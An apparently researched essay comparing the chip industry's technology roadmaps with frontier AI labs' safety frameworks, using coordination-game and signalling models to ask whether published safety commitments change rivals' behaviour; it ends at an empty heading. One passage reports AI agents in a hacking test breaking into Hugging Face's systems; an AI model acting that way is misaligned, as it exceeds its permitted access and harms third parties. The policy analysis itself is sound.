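# Chip industry roadmaps as coordination devices, and what they imply for AI safety commitments

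## The chip roadmaps and the AI safety frameworks in outline

From 1992 to 2016, competing chip makers published a series of technology roadmaps. The firms were all American at first and later came from five regions of the world. A roadmap here is a table of technical targets by year that many firms agree on and regularly revise. The table showed how fine the details on a chip would have to be in a given year, and the accompanying chapters listed the machines, materials and methods the industry still lacked.

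Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have published frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It also sets out the tests it will run, the safeguards it will add and the decisions it will make if a system has those abilities.

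In both cases, rivals shared their technical intentions with each other. The chip industry did so for 24 years before stopping, so there is a fairly long record to compare with the three years of AI frameworks.

### Chips, nodes and Moore's law

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The circuit is mostly transistors, which are tiny switches, and the wires that join them. In the mid-1990s one chip held as many as 20 million transistors, according to the National Research Council's *Defining a Decade* (1997).

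Factories build these circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon that they later cut into many chips. For each layer, a machine shines light through a patterned plate (the mask) onto a light-sensitive coating (the resist), a step called lithography. Other machines then etch material away, deposit new films or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Between steps the factory cleans and measures the wafer, and at the end it tests and packages the chips.

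No chipmaker builds all this equipment itself. It buys lithography machines from one supplier, resist from another, measuring instruments from a third, and the rest from dozens of other specialised firms. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), by two men who worked at the research consortium SEMATECH, shows the range of trades involved. US chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, and the US government at first provided half its funding. Its early planners drew up topics for about 30 workshops, including lithography, etching, implantation, cleaning, robotics and factory buildings. The firms' products also have to work together. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until somebody sells a resist that can hold those lines and an instrument that can measure them, and each of these can take years to develop.

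The chip industry measures its progress in technology nodes, which are generations of manufacturing named by a length such as 250 nanometres (0.25 micrometres, roughly a three-hundredth of the width of a hair). Each node's length is about 0.7 times the previous one's. Because 0.7 times 0.7 is about one half, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) lists the nodes as 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32, 22 and 16 nanometres. Two nodes halve the length, so if each node takes T years, the length is multiplied by 0.5^(1/(2T)) each year. The length therefore falls by 10.9 percent a year if a node takes three years, and by 15.9 percent if it takes two.

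Moore's law describes the pace of this progress and has no basis in physics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he lowered the expected pace to a doubling about every two years. The planners of the 1994 roadmap worked with another version, a fourfold increase every three years. A new node every three years would only double the number of components, so the rest of the increase had to come from larger chips and more compact circuit designs.

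### The roadmaps from 1987 to 2016

Industry-wide planning began before there was a full roadmap. Spencer and Seidel recount that between June 1987 and March 1988, about 20 planners from SEMATECH's future member companies led a series of workshops on what US firms needed to be competitive again by 1990 to 1993. The lithography group already saw that new machines took so long to develop that the industry had to choose among the options quickly if it wanted 0.35-micrometre technology by 1993. The workshops became the basis of SEMATECH's first five-year plan.

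The next attempt came from Washington. Congress set up a National Advisory Committee on Semiconductors in 1988, and in April 1991 the committee's technology group and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people to a workshop in North Carolina. The workshop was about MicroTech 2000, a proposal to have a 0.12-micrometre process and a one-gigabit memory chip ready by 2000, about one generation sooner than forecasters expected. Readers in the industry generally thought the acceleration was technically possible but were less sure that it would be profitable.

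The committee was due to close in 1992, and it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, to carry on the work. Gordon Moore, by then chairman of Intel, led the association's technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, and drew up the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in working groups. The roadmap covered 15 years and set out what each of five successive generations of chips would need, whereas MicroTech 2000 had aimed at a single generation. Although the roadmap's purpose was to keep the United States ahead, the association gave the documents away to readers worldwide.

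A second edition followed in 1994, projecting feature sizes of 0.07 micrometres in 2010. Almost 300 people attended the final meeting. Some experts doubted that the industry could keep pace with Moore's law for so long, but the planners could not agree on any rule for a slowdown, so they left the pace unchanged. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the exercise cost about $1 million a year, and they conceded that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written.

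The third and last national edition was the Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997). Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined the American one, and in 1998 they issued the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a revision of the 1997 text. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022), full revisions appeared in odd-numbered years until 2013, with partial updates in the years between. The museum adds that the ITRS gave a very diverse supply chain a common platform for communication, and that equipment and materials makers in particular used it to guide their research.

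The last edition, dated 2015, came out in July 2016. Its editors had shifted their attention from shrinking transistors to the uses of chips, because they expected shrinking to reach its limit within the 15-year outlook. A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), continues under the IEEE, a professional association of engineers.

### AI labs and their frameworks from 2023 to 2026

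Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what any current model can do. A model gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, and its developers cannot fully predict what those abilities will be. They find out by testing, so a safety framework needs a rule for what to do when testing reveals a dangerous one.

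That rule is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The company reserves them for risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

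The first of the safety frameworks was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy paired levels of capability with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its own framework, and 16 companies at a summit in Seoul each promised to write one.

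Anthropic and OpenAI then revised their frameworks. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists version 2.0, from October 2024, and admits several small lapses under the first version. One round of tests, for example, finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025. In the May edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the document as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections.

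In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework. The new version added two kinds of publication, regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a list of safety goals. Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. The last, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

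Meanwhile, lawmakers were making parts of this voluntary practice mandatory. GovAI counts the frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

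The frameworks came under strain in the second half of 2026. During a test of hacking skill, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework because a new model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had become the company's first model to cross that threshold. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and now considered them sufficient for release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should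 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the nearest thing to a joint document among the American companies. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord fills one page and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, but leaves the companies to police themselves. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.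 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), paired such voluntary steps with a call for legislation that would, among other things, regulate the pace of AI development.

### A date and a trigger

Chip roadmaps and AI safety frameworks are superficially similar, since both link a level of technology to a list of things that somebody must have ready. Comparing one entry from each shows how they differ.

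| | Chip roadmap of 1994 | OpenAI's framework of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of technology | Details 0.25 micrometres wide, and memory chips of 256 megabits | A model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| When | 1998 | Whenever OpenAI finds that a model can do this |
| What must be ready | The machines, materials and methods to make such chips | Strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
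| Who decided on it | Working groups from many companies, universities and government | OpenAI |

The chip entry is a dated target. In 1994, a maker of lithography machines could count back from 1998 to work out when to finish a design, and could expect the makers of resist and masks to do the same. A rival can also measure the width of a line on a chip for itself. Other labs can see from OpenAI's threshold what OpenAI intends to do if a certain event happens, but they have no date to plan around, and they depend on OpenAI to judge whether the event has happened. That judgement can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its own thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

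The dates were not especially accurate. The 1994 planners allowed three years for each node and expected 0.18 micrometres in 2001. *The Race to Point One Eight* (Diefendorff, 1998) reported that all the major microprocessor makers would get there in 1999, two years early. AI labs sometimes set dates too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for attacking its own safeguards that would match the outside hackers it pays to try. The company met the goal in October 2026. But the roadmap lists only Anthropic's goals for itself, and no rival or supplier has agreed to work to it.

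The comparison raises three questions. The first is how competing chip firms came to plan their research from a shared roadmap. The second is when the roadmaps became "performative" and why the industry gave them up. "Performative" can mean either that a forecast comes true because people act on it or that people maintain it for show. The third is whether one AI lab's safety framework can change what a rival lab does, or whether labs publish frameworks mainly to influence what customers, employees and governments think of them.

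## Coordination, commitment and signalling told apart

Economists and philosophers distinguish coordination devices from signals. A coordination device is a public statement that changes what rivals or partners do by changing what each expects the others to do. A signal is an act meant to change what an audience believes about whoever performs it. A published plan can be both. But if a safety framework convinces a government that a lab is responsible, and no other lab changes what it does, the framework has worked only as a signal.

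### Forecasts, targets, promises and triggers

Roadmaps and frameworks mix four kinds of statement. A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen. If it doesn't happen, the writer was mistaken but hasn't broken a promise. A target is a result that somebody means to reach by a certain date. The 1994 roadmap's target of 0.25-micrometre features in 1998 applied to the whole industry, so no single firm was responsible for meeting it.

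A promise commits its writer to do something, and only the writer can break it. A trigger ties an action to a condition instead of a date. Triggers often come with promises, as in Anthropic's original promise to pause if a model's capabilities outpaced its protections.

Readers can use a statement for a different purpose than the writer did. For example, a resist maker could treat the industry's target for 1998 as a forecast of when customers would start buying.

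### A chipmaker and a supplier choose a date

Suppose a chipmaker and a supplier of lithography machines must each pick a year to be ready for a new generation of chips. If they pick the same year, each gains 3, in arbitrary units. If they pick different years, one has spent money on something it cannot yet use or sell, and each gets 0. This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching whatever the others choose.

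If both firms pick at random among four years, they match one time in four, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. Any date that both have seen, and that each knows the other has seen, raises this to 3. Nobody has to enforce the date, because neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. In his philosophical study *Convention* (1969), Lewis pointed out that the parties do not even have to promise anything. They can declare their present intentions and keep the right to change their minds, since each will want to do what it has led the other to expect.

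People can sometimes coordinate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described asking people in New Haven where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point because it stands out enough to settle "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". He later told the Richmond Fed that open negotiations also need something to bring people to a common expectation.

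A focal point has to be conspicuous, but it doesn't have to be a good choice. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of two colleagues who want to eat together in a town where the most obvious meeting place serves the worst food. If they can talk, they will agree on a better restaurant and both go there.

For a date to work in this way, it is not enough that everyone has heard it. If a chipmaker wrote privately to ten suppliers and named the same year to each, all ten would know the year, but none would know that the other nine did. What they need is common knowledge. Lewis's definition, which Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes and reconstructs, starts from some state of affairs, such as the publication of a roadmap. The date is common knowledge in the industry if three conditions hold:

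- everyone in the industry has reason to believe that the roadmap came out;
- its publication gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe this too;
- its publication gives everyone reason to believe that the date is 1998.

If people also have reason to think that others draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, each has reason to believe that the others expect 1998, that the others expect everyone to expect it, and so on. Lewis came to regret the word "knowledge" because the shared belief may be false. A false belief matters little to the chipmaker and the supplier, who can still coordinate on 1998 even if an impartial forecaster would have said 1997.

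In practice, the chipmaker and the supplier may prefer different dates. Suppose 1998 is worth 3 to the chipmaker and 2 to the supplier, while 2000 is worth 2 to the chipmaker and 3 to the supplier. Schelling gave 44 people a choice between heads and tails with the same payoffs in dollars. Of the 22 who would have earned more from tails, 15 still chose heads because they expected their partners to choose it. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people had to split $16 by writing down matching claims, after one had offered a $2 reward and the other had demanded half. A mediator with no power over either suggested $5, and all 15 respondents wrote claims that fitted the suggestion. So an outsider's public proposal can settle a dispute even when each party would have preferred something else.

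Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, modelled firms that want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, as they might when choosing a compatibility standard. In the model, talk helped the firms coordinate more often, but even a small conflict of interest kept them from always succeeding.

### What talk can convey when it costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. A statement about next year's plans is mostly cheap talk, while the width of a line on a finished chip can be verified.

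Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether a listener should believe a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. In the date game, a supplier's announcement that its machine will arrive in 1998 passes both tests. If the chipmaker believes the announcement, the supplier wants to deliver in 1998. A supplier that secretly planned for 2000 would gain nothing by saying 1998.

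*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can also carry some information when the speaker has a moderate reason to exaggerate. In the model, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier's machine is somewhere between 0 and 100 percent ready, with all values equally likely, and that the supplier would like the chipmaker to think it 10 points readier than it is. The chipmaker cannot trust an exact figure, because the supplier would always add to it. But if the supplier can only say "early" (below 30) or "advanced" (above 30), the chipmaker will guess 15 or 65, the middle of each interval. A supplier at exactly 30 would like the guess to be 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the two words. Below 30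 "early" serves the supplier better, and above 30 "advanced" does, so the supplier has no reason to lie. If the supplier's wish to exaggerate is stronger, talk has to become vaguer, until it conveys nothing.

### Two labs that would both rather be careful

In this example, two AI labs can each be careful or hasty with their next model. The table shows one lab's payoffs in two different games, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

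| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Assurance game** | | |
| Lab is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Lab is hasty | 3 | 2 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | |
| Lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Lab is hasty | 5 | 1 |

In an assurance game, a lab does best by being careful only if its rival is careful too. Suppose a careful lab gets 4 if its rival is careful and 0 if not, while a hasty lab gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if not. If the rival is careful with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for a careful lab and 2 + p for a hasty one, so care has the higher expected payoff when p is above two thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be careful therefore expects to do better by hurrying, even though both labs would be better off if both were careful.

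Lewis pointed out that the confidence a party needs depends on what it stands to lose, and that this confidence is harder to reach when more parties are involved. In one of his examples, a millionaire offers to share out a fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends $10, but nobody sensible would send the money. The problem is milder with five labs, but it remains. If one hasty lab is enough to spoil things for the careful ones, a lab that treats its four rivals' choices as independent has to think each rival about 90 percent likely to be careful before the chance that all four are careful exceeds two thirds.

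A published promise could raise p, but only if the rival believes it. "We will be careful" is self-committing here, since a lab that expects the promise to work would rather keep it and get 4 than break it and get 3. It isn't self-signalling, because a lab that means to be hasty also wants its rival to be careful, since it then gets 3 rather than 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the listener therefore learns nothing from such a message. Farrell and Rabin saw the logic but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

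Experiments have since supported both sides. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had students in Barcelona play the game for money, including a version with exactly the two-thirds threshold. Without messages, players took the risky, cooperative option 40 percent of the time. When one player in each pair could first write down an intention, this rose to 90 percent. Most of the benefit disappeared if the sender had to act before writing the message. Likewise, if rivals suspect that a lab fixed its plans before writing its framework, they have less reason to believe the framework.

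Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got a less encouraging result in Manchester, where both players announced their intentions at once. Even after both had announced cooperation, fewer than half of their choices kept to it, and pairs reached the best outcome only 18.5 percent of the time. In a nearly identical game, the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, so nobody had a reason to mislead, and players kept to a joint announcement more than 96 percent of the time. Aumann's argument predicts this.

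In the Manchester game, cooperating was worthwhile only for a player at least seven-eighths confident that the other would cooperate. Another version of the Barcelona game had the same threshold, yet players still cooperated about nine times in ten when messages were allowed, so the threshold alone does not explain why the two experiments' results differed. It may have mattered that only one player sent a message in Barcelona, though neither experiment tested this. Publication can help in an assurance game, but these results don't justify an estimate of how much.

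### Two labs that each gain from haste

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by being hasty whatever the others do, though all would prefer joint care to joint haste. Suppose a lab believes its rival will be careful with probability p. With the payoffs in the table, the lab can expect 3p from care and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from haste. Haste is better by 1 + p, which is positive whatever the lab believes about its rival. More trust in the rival increases this advantage, from 1 when the rival is certain to be hasty to 2 when it is certain to be careful.

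In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise of care is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. Charness included this game as a check on the main experiment. Senders announced cooperation 80 percent of the time, but players defected in 90 percent of their choices.

Publication alone can therefore solve the date game, and it can help in the assurance game if rivals believe what is published. It fails in the prisoner's dilemma unless something changes the payoffs.

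Commitment is one way to change the payoffs. A party commits itself when it makes breaking its word impossible or ensures that doing so would leave it worse off. Schelling's examples come from military deterrence, where a country can make a threat believable by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path or by staking its national honour. For a lab, the equivalent could be a contract or law that penalises haste. If the penalty is more than 2, care becomes the lab's best choice in both games, whatever the rival does.

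How many labs have to commit depends on the game. In the assurance game, one is enough, because its rival can then count on it to be careful, and gets 4 for being careful too but only 3 otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that binds itself alone gets 0 while its rival gets 5, so both need the penalty. Alternatively, one lab could bind itself to be careful only as long as its rival is. The rival would then get 3 for being careful and 1 otherwise, so it should choose care, provided the first lab can see what the rival is doing in time to respond.

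### If the labs meet again

The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the labs play once, but real labs release one model after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each lab is careful until the other is hasty and is hasty from then on, which economists call a trigger strategy. Let w be the weight a lab gives to the next round relative to the present one, so that 0.8 means the next round counts for 80 percent as much. Permanent care is worth 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Care does at least as well as cheating if w is 0.5 or more.

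This is a serious objection to the claim that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. If w is 0.8, two labs that follow the trigger strategy get 15 each over the whole series, and two that are always hasty get 5 each. If one follows the strategy and the other is always hasty, the first gets 4 and the second gets 9. Those are the payoffs of an assurance game, and cooperation is easy to reach in it, because a lab does better by following the strategy if it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival will too. Publicly stating the strategy could therefore help. Farrell and Rabin discuss the same possibility for two firms that want to restrict output and keep prices high. An invitation to collude is not self-signalling either, yet antitrust law disapproves of it, and they think the law is broadly right to expect such talk to work.

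But repeated play supports cooperation only if labs care about later rounds and can see each other cheat. If a lab can be hasty for two rounds before its rival notices, w has to be at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. If a lab believes that the next model will decide the whole race, it gives later rounds almost no weight and is effectively playing the one-round game.

### If a lab does not know its rival's payoffs

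Everyone in these games is also assumed to know the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often treat it as a coordination game, because they want to cooperate if the other person does. Most of Charness's players didn't treat it that way. Companies' payoffs may be just as hard to know, and people disagree about whether AI labs face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

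This uncertainty is enough to prevent care. A lab with the assurance payoffs may not know whether its rival has the same payoffs or those of the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a rival with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs will be hasty. If the lab thinks there is more than a one-third chance that it faces such a rival, the probability that the rival takes care is below two thirds, so the lab should be hasty too. A promise of care would not help the lab tell which type of rival it faces, since both types would make it.

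A costly signal could help. People believe such a signal because sending it would be too expensive for a party that lacked the quality it shows. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard model. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone better at the job in this model, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is more than 1, the higher wage is not worth the cost to the less productive workers, and if it is less than 2, the higher wage is worth the cost to the more productive ones. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. If education cost everyone the same, all the workers would make the same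 choice and the employer would learn nothing.

The two kinds of AI lab are harder to sort. Suppose a lab's rival has the assurance payoffs and will be hasty unless it is convinced that the lab will be careful. If the lab also has the assurance payoffs, it gains 2 by convincing the rival, because both move from haste to care. If it has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it gains 4, because it can stay hasty and collect 5 instead of 1. To separate the two, a signal must lower the first lab's payoff by less than 2 and the second's by more than 4. Writing a framework lowers both by about the same amount. Delaying a model might come closer, since delay should do more harm to a lab that is more eager to be first.

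Reputation can take the place of signalling costs. Spence left reputation out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. There are few leading AI labs and they publish repeatedly, so a record of kept promises could make a new promise more believable, at least where outsiders can check the record.

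## How the roadmap lined up rivals' research

The chipmaker and the supplier in the date game could agree on a year by phone. In 1994 the US chip industry needed similar agreement among SEMATECH's 13 chipmakers, which together made over 80 percent of the country's chips, and a far larger number of suppliers and laboratories. Many of these organisations competed with one another.

### Why rivals wanted a common target

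The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, traces the need for a shared plan to a change in where research took place. Intel kept its researchers close to the factory floor, and in its early days it left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Its success encouraged other chipmakers to do the same, and the long-range work moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments. These organisations depended on each other's results but did not fully know each other's plans. A chemist developing a resist, for instance, might not know what a lens designer at another company had promised a customer. Mody argues that they needed a target everyone could aim for without knowing exactly what the others were doing, and Moore's law, as written into the roadmap, provided it.

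Intel also had a reason to help write a roadmap that its competitors could read. Miller and O'Leary (2002) interviewed Intel's executives for *The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets*, which studied how the company decided on large investments between 1996 and 2000. Its chief executive told them that Intel's trade secrets lay in how it combined machines into a complete process. It could therefore work with competitors on "the stand-alone pieces", such as a lithography machine, which was much cheaper for the industry than having each firm develop its own. In 1984, Congress had also eased antitrust law for joint research.

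### From headline figures to detailed needs

The 1992 planners began with a short table of the main figures for the current generation and the next five. The table set feature sizes, memory capacities and a processing cost, which for 1998 was $3.80 per square centimetre of wafer. The feature sizes and chip complexity continued past trends.

Eleven working groups then worked out what their fields would need to reach those figures. They covered subjects such as lithography, packaging, factory buildings and the wiring between transistors. According to Spencer and Seidel, each group wrote a rough draft, revised it with its members and circulated a new version before the workshop, with the main issues marked for discussion. In Texas the 200 or so participants alternated between separate and joint sessions. The lithography group, for example, had to compare notes with the wiring and materials groups.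 The whole workshop debated any remaining disputes at the end.

At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004), Robert Doering of the chipmaker Texas Instruments called the first edition of the roadmap "a pretty rushed job" by later standards. For the 1994 edition, the planners merged three management committees into one and reduced the working groups to eight. They also had each group agree on its chapter beforehand, so the final meeting in Boulder, Colorado, took only a day even though almost 300 people came. Each group's leaders presented a summary, and the audience debated it.

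The 1992 planners also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allotting 35 percent to lithography, 25 percent to wiring and etching, 20 percent to cleaning and stripping, 15 percent to furnaces and implantation, and 5 percent to measurement. Under this split, lithography was to cost no more than $1.33 per square centimetre in 1998. The total cost per square centimetre was supposed to fall from $4.00 in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007, while circuit features shrank to a fifth of their width. A lithography supplier could not charge whatever a better machine cost and still meet these targets, because any overspending would have to come out of somebody else's share.

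Nobody could enforce the roadmap's targets. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) stressed that taking part did not commit a company to meeting them, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims. But as in the date game, most suppliers had a good reason to keep to the schedule anyway.

### White, yellow and red

The 1997 edition colour-coded the entries in its tables. White meant a solution existed, yellow meant researchers were pursuing one, and red meant nobody knew of one. One red entry, according to Semiconductor Digest, was a memory cell of 0.09 square micrometres, due in 2003.

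The colours helped readers judge how far to rely on a date. If the lithography entry for a year was yellow and the insulator entry was red, a lens maker could see that its own machine was unlikely to delay that generation. But a reader who saw too much red might stop believing the schedule. The committee in charge of the 1997 edition was already worried about the amount of red and wrote that the industry had become more "idea limited".

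Over the next few years, the red entries moved closer to the present. Semiconductor Digest likened those in the 1999 edition to a brick wall at the 70-nanometre generation, due in 2008. The 2001 ITRS noted that most of the red entries were no more than five years away.

By 2005 the editors had added a fourth grade for stopgap solutions. Because some readers treated every number in the tables as sure to happen, the editors also warned that red numbers were not targets. The industry expected to reach some red values eventually, perhaps late, but never expected to reach others, either because engineers would find a way around the problem or because progress would stop.

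### The 180-nanometre generation in the tables

The 1997 edition moved 180-nanometre chips up to 1999 from 2001, the date in the 1994 edition. The Semiconductor Industry Association listed what each supplier would have to provide. These are some of the entries:

| Part of the process | Requirement for 1999 |
|---|---|
| Lithography machine | Print closely packed lines 180 nanometres wide over an area of 25 by 32 millimetres, stay in focus over a depth of 0.7 micrometres, and align each layer with the others to within 65 nanometres |
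| Resist | Form a layer 0.5 to 0.7 micrometres thick, in which a baking error of one degree Celsius changes a line's width by 5 nanometres |
| Mask | A square quartz plate 152 millimetres wide |
| Etching | Leave transistor gates 140 nanometres wide, with a variation of no more than 14 nanometres |

The resist had to be thin enough for the lens to keep the whole layer in focus, but thick enough to survive etching, which wears away the resist along with the material underneath. The resist maker was therefore designing for two machines that other companies were still developing.

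The etching figure of 14 nanometres was also a shared budget, covering errors from the mask, the lens, the resist and the etching. An oven that ran one degree too hot would use up 5 nanometres of it. The size of the mask depended on the lens. If the lens shrank the pattern fourfold, as many did, an area of 25 by 32 millimetres on the wafer needed a pattern of 100 by 128 millimetres on the mask, which fits on a 152-millimetre plate. For the following generation, the planners wanted a larger printed area and a plate 230 millimetres wide, so mask makers would need new equipment.

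The 2005 edition put the first trial machines two to three years ahead of production, so suppliers would have needed them by 1996 or 1997 for this generation's production in 1999. A supplier that relied on the 1994 edition would have planned its trial machines for 1998 or 1999, and the 1997 edition came out too late to correct that plan. Suppliers that were ready in time must have learned the new date earlier, probably in the negotiations between chipmakers and suppliers that Miller and O'Leary describe. At least for this generation, those negotiations seem to have mattered more than the published table.

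### The cost of a late part

A chip generation needs all its parts at once, so a small risk of delay at each supplier becomes a large risk of delay for the whole generation. If each of four suppliers independently has a 90 percent chance of being on time, the chance that everything is ready is about 66 percent. With ten suppliers, it is about 35 percent.

Miller and O'Leary estimated what a delay might cost Intel. In their hypothetical case, the 250-nanometre process arrives three months after the Pentium II, the processor Intel designed for it, so the company has to make the chip with the older 350-nanometre process. Each wafer yields 58 working chips instead of 120, and the cost of a finished processor rises from $70 to $94. For 20 million processors, the extra cost is $480 million, or 5.7 percent of Intel's operating income in 1998. The estimate leaves out the losses of suppliers whose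 machines are ready on time and have to wait.

The roadmap cost about $1 million a year. It would have been worth that much to Intel alone if it lowered the company's yearly risk of such a delay by 0.2 percentage points. The $1 million may not include the experts' time, but if the full cost was ten times higher, a reduction of about 2 points would have been enough.

The roadmap did not prevent every mismatch. In October 1997 Intel gave up its plan to make 180-nanometre chips on larger wafers because the equipment would not be ready. That was partly why it postponed Merced, a large new processor it had counted on making more cheaply on those wafers. The shared schedule did help Intel's chip designers find out early that they had to change their plans.

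### How the dates reached company budgets

Once the industry had agreed on a roadmap, each firm decided for itself whether to follow it, argue for changes or leave the consortium. Intel followed it closely enough to use it when approving spending. Managers seeking money for a project had to show that it would earn a positive return and that it fit the company's own technology roadmap, which Intel based on the dates it shared with suppliers.

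Intel's roadmap listed when each new process would be ready, how densely it would pack transistors and how much a unit of factory capacity would cost. Chip designers needed this information early because laying out a processor for a particular process could take about a hundred engineer-years, and they would have to redo the work if they chose the wrong process.

Intel also shared the dates with companies that made computers and software, showing them parts of its plans up to two years before a launch under confidentiality agreements. A small software firm might not trust Intel's promises about a future chip, so Intel also briefed independent analysts. These analysts sold newsletters to the whole industry and would lose customers if their assessments were unreliable. Their newsletters gave the software firm some outside evidence before it invested.

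Chipmakers sometimes paid to keep the schedule on track. In 1995 Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola decided that a machine from Silicon Valley Group, a fairly small lithography supplier, would suit all three for the 250- and 180-nanometre generations. They jointly bought a stake in the company to make sure it could deliver enough machines. In 1997 Intel joined Motorola and AMD, its direct competitor in processors, to put $250 million into research at three government laboratories. The research was on extreme ultraviolet lithography, a possible successor to existing lithography for printing details of 100 nanometres and below.

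These joint investments are the clearest evidence that rivals lined up their research, because the companies spent money on a shared need. But Miller and O'Leary studied a single, very profitable company and had no comparison case without a roadmap. Without a roadmap, Intel and its largest suppliers might still have matched many of their dates through ordinary contracts. Smaller suppliers probably had more to gain from a public document because they had less contact with the big chipmakers.

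### Suppliers, consortia and public funders

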